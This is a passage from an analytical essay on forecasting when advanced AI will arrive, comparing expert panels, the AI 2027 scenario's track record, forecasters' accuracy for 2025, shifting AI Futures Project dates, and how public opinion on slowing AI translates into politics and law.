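An expert panel gives a much later date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated in April and May the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median expert said 80%, and gave 2050 as the median year if it happened. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, the date by which the overall chance reaches 50% is roughly 2057. That is when the chance assuming it happens before 2100 reaches 62.5% (80% × 62.5% = 50%),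 about halfway between the experts' 50% and 75% dates.

The panel's definition also requires AGI to be commercially available and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. If companies stopped releasing their best models but kept using them for research, as some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI now suggest, AGI by this definition would arrive later, even if those models improved as fast as ever.

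Panels can also forecast the reactions themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the same panel predicted when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. To turn a date that assumes no slowdown into a realistic one, a forecaster would also need to know how long such restrictions last and whether they affect development. Sarma and colleagues leave this out of their analysis and largely assume that investment and improvement will continue. They name public backlash and regulation among the things that could prove them wrong.

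Few forecasters publish dates both with and without a slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues moved their date for AI that can do one-month tasks from 2029 to 2033 to allow for slower growth in compute, and Oscar moved the date for TED-AI seven to nine months later to allow for deliberate pacing. These delays aren't comparable, because Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the slowdown would happen, while Oscar weighted each possible delay by its probability.

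A survey could measure the effect of the wording directly by asking a random half of its respondents to assume no disruption. Grace and colleagues already assign question formats at random, so they could easily do this. Their closest question asked how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade with half as much of some input, such as funding or researchers' effort. Respondents thought that every input mattered, and that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most. But Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because so many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have prevented any progress.

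### *AI 2027* as a track record

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes human reactions in detail. In early 2027, China steals the leading American company's model. Later that year, an employee quits and leaks evidence of danger to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The scenario has two endings, one for each outcome of the vote.

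*AI 2027* is only partly a prediction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland says that he and his co-authors tried to choose the most likely course for broad matters such as timing and government involvement. They knew that many of the details were unlikely, but a story that contained only the most likely event each month would have been too calm. For example, a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month probably won't happen in any one month, but it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years (1 − 0.97^24). It would therefore be unfair to count every invented incident that didn't happen as a failed forecast.

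The date in the title, 2027, was roughly Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the team began writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, but rewriting the story to match would have taken a lot of work.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's pace with the real one. At a pace of 75%, changes that take nine months in the scenario took twelve in reality. The paper puts the overall pace of measurable progress at about 65%. By August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

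They thought the scenario had been very accurate about the automation of coding in early 2026, but less so about China. In the scenario, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and made acquiring compute for them a priority. Nothing like that seems to have happened. But the scenario was fairly accurate about China's position. It put China about six months behind the leading American company, and the gap on the ECI was about four months. Its estimate of 12% for China's share of the world's compute also still looked reasonable.

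Lifland and colleagues' largest numerical error was in public salience, meaning how prominent AI is in people's minds. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no progress towards their prediction. They wondered whether they should have picked another measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters can make almost any record look good if they replace measures that gave bad results.

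The newsletter Second Thoughts found a bigger problem with the 65% figure. It mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors themselves estimated that uplift, the extent to which AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that the leading AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

By November the result for uplift had reversed. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this change was probably real, and some came from using a new and very uncertain estimate. The scenario's central claim is that AI will speed up its own development, so its grade depends heavily on a quantity that researchers can barely measure.

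### Whether forecasters misjudge people more than machines

A better test would use more forecasters and choose the questions in advance. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI, did this at the end of 2024 by collecting predictions for 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
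|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

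At first sight, forecasters predicted AI capability much more accurately than human reactions. The worst benchmark forecast was too low by about a quarter, whereas revenue was almost twice what they forecast and public concern was less than a third of what they forecast.

But a test score can't exceed 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can be. Forecasters expected models to fail 38% of Cybench tasks, and the models failed 18%. Proportionally, that error is about as large as the one for revenue. The survey had only two questions about society, so it is weak evidence that such questions are harder to forecast in general.

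For 2025, forecasters underestimated the money going into AI, which speeds it up, and overestimated alarm, which might slow it down. This is the opposite of Schubert's sleepwalk bias, but hardly anyone was alarmed that year, so 2025 is a poor test of how people respond to a visible threat.

Forecasters' mistake about hacking also came partly from misjudging how companies would react. Many expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, because these might attract scrutiny, but companies reported them anyway.

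These 421 people weren't typical. Most heard about the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030. Other groups did worse on technical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, but METR measured one of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Grace and colleagues' respondents thought AI would need 27 years to solve something as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. It took three years, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

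Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions of AI progress by several groups, and his own, over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Skill at predicting politics evidently doesn't transfer easily to predicting AI, and skill at predicting AI may not transfer easily to predicting politics.

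*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside assessment, found a similar pattern in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rated three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and only one as clearly wrong. The wrong one, that open-source models would fade, depended on what companies chose to give away. Together with the errors about Chinese consolidation and public salience, this suggests that forecasters are somewhat worse at predicting human decisions. But the sample is small, and the graders chose which predictions to count.

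### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The project's forecast dates have moved by years in both directions since *AI 2027* came out. In April 2025, the team's model gave December 2028 as the median for a superhuman coder. Lifland distrusted the model and gave 2030 as his own median. Later forecasts are for the Automated Coder, a slightly weaker milestone.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
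|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | New measurements |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and measurements |

Most of the delay in December came from corrections to the model. With Lifland's settings, the model's central run put the superhuman coder five years later than before. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help research before coding was fully automated. The old model had not accounted for research getting harder, and it contained a bug. The changes to compute and staff described earlier added another two years. Revised settings added the last year, including about seven months because the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than expected, which is the only part of the delay that clearly came from new evidence about AI capability.

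The change in April was mostly a response to evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that METR's new tasks and the latest models led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one. That removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at a steady 4 months each, while his date moved by about a year and a half. Up to a third of the change therefore came from his judgement of a single model, and the rest came mainly from measurements.

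In August the forecasters began extending the trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that the Automated Coder would arrive when it reached 20. He assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. That number would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. The full model gives an earlier date, partly because it allows AI to speed up its own improvement. Extending the trends in revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident.

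The group's decision in August to assume no deliberate slowdown probably made little difference to the dates, since the forecasters had hardly allowed for one before.

METR's report was the biggest reason for the November update, though the forecasters also used other evidence, such as Anthropic's figures on how much of its research was automated. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that an AI able to replace all human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, every forecaster in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

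Most of these revisions are at least as large as the seven to nine months that Oscar added for deliberate pacing, so an observer who sees AI reach a milestone a year late couldn't conclude that people had slowed it down. The forecast might have been wrong about the technology. Politics could still matter, because Oscar's figure averages many futures without a slowdown with a few that have a long one.

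### What people say they want

Most Americans say they want slower AI progress. In a poll of US adults reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026), 64% chose "too fast", including majorities of both parties, and 8% chose "too slowly". In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites that figure and finds more negative than positive views in all five surveys it compares.

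The surveys agree, so the wording of a single question probably didn't produce the result. But the 73% combines people who are very worried with people who are only somewhat worried, and people who think AI is developing too fast may not support a particular law. Someone may want AI to slow down because of jobs, electricity bills or fake videos, and a limit on training new models would do little about any of these soon.

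AI researchers could also add to the pressure. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of them favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found researchers divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better. The two surveys asked different questions, so we can't use them to measure how much opinion has changed. The survey Sandle reports also groups support for slowing with support for stopping, so we can't tell how many researchers would support a ban like the one Bernie Sanders wants.

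In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. This doesn't contradict Sandle's report, because people can expect a good outcome and still want to reach it more slowly.

*Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) surveyed 32 countries and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so public opposition is strong where it could most affect frontier AI development. This regional difference could also make an international slowdown harder to arrange, since governments in more enthusiastic countries would face less pressure at home to join one.

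### From opinion to votes and laws

An opinion can be common and still have little effect on elections. At the end of 2025, only about one American in 160 named technology as the country's most important problem. A politician may lose nothing by ignoring the majority on an issue that few people vote on, especially if well-funded companies are lobbying on the other side. The AP-NORC result also gives neither party an obvious advantage, because when most voters in both parties agree, a candidate gains only if the opponent takes the unpopular side.

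Politicians seem to have noticed the mood. Berkowitz described legislators concluding before the midterm elections that they could win votes by cracking down on AI. This is evidence of what politicians believed, but to test whether they were right, researchers could compare the results of similar candidates who took different positions on AI.

The strongest evidence that public opinion changes law comes from local government, where public pressure led to the wave of data centre moratoriums. But that pressure came mainly from worries about energy costs, so the moratoriums don't measure fear of advanced AI. Even on data centres, discontent can be hard to turn into law, as the failed campaign in Ohio shows.

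National politicians have acted mainly on narrower problems. The European Union banned apps that make fake nude images, as most voters wanted, but the ban doesn't restrict frontier development. Trump's order in June followed a striking demonstration of hacking ability, and the industry got the order weakened before he signed it. By early December, two months after the AP-NORC poll, Congress still hadn't passed a law to slow frontier AI. Two months is too short to show that it won't, but the leading models' time horizon now doubles in less than four.
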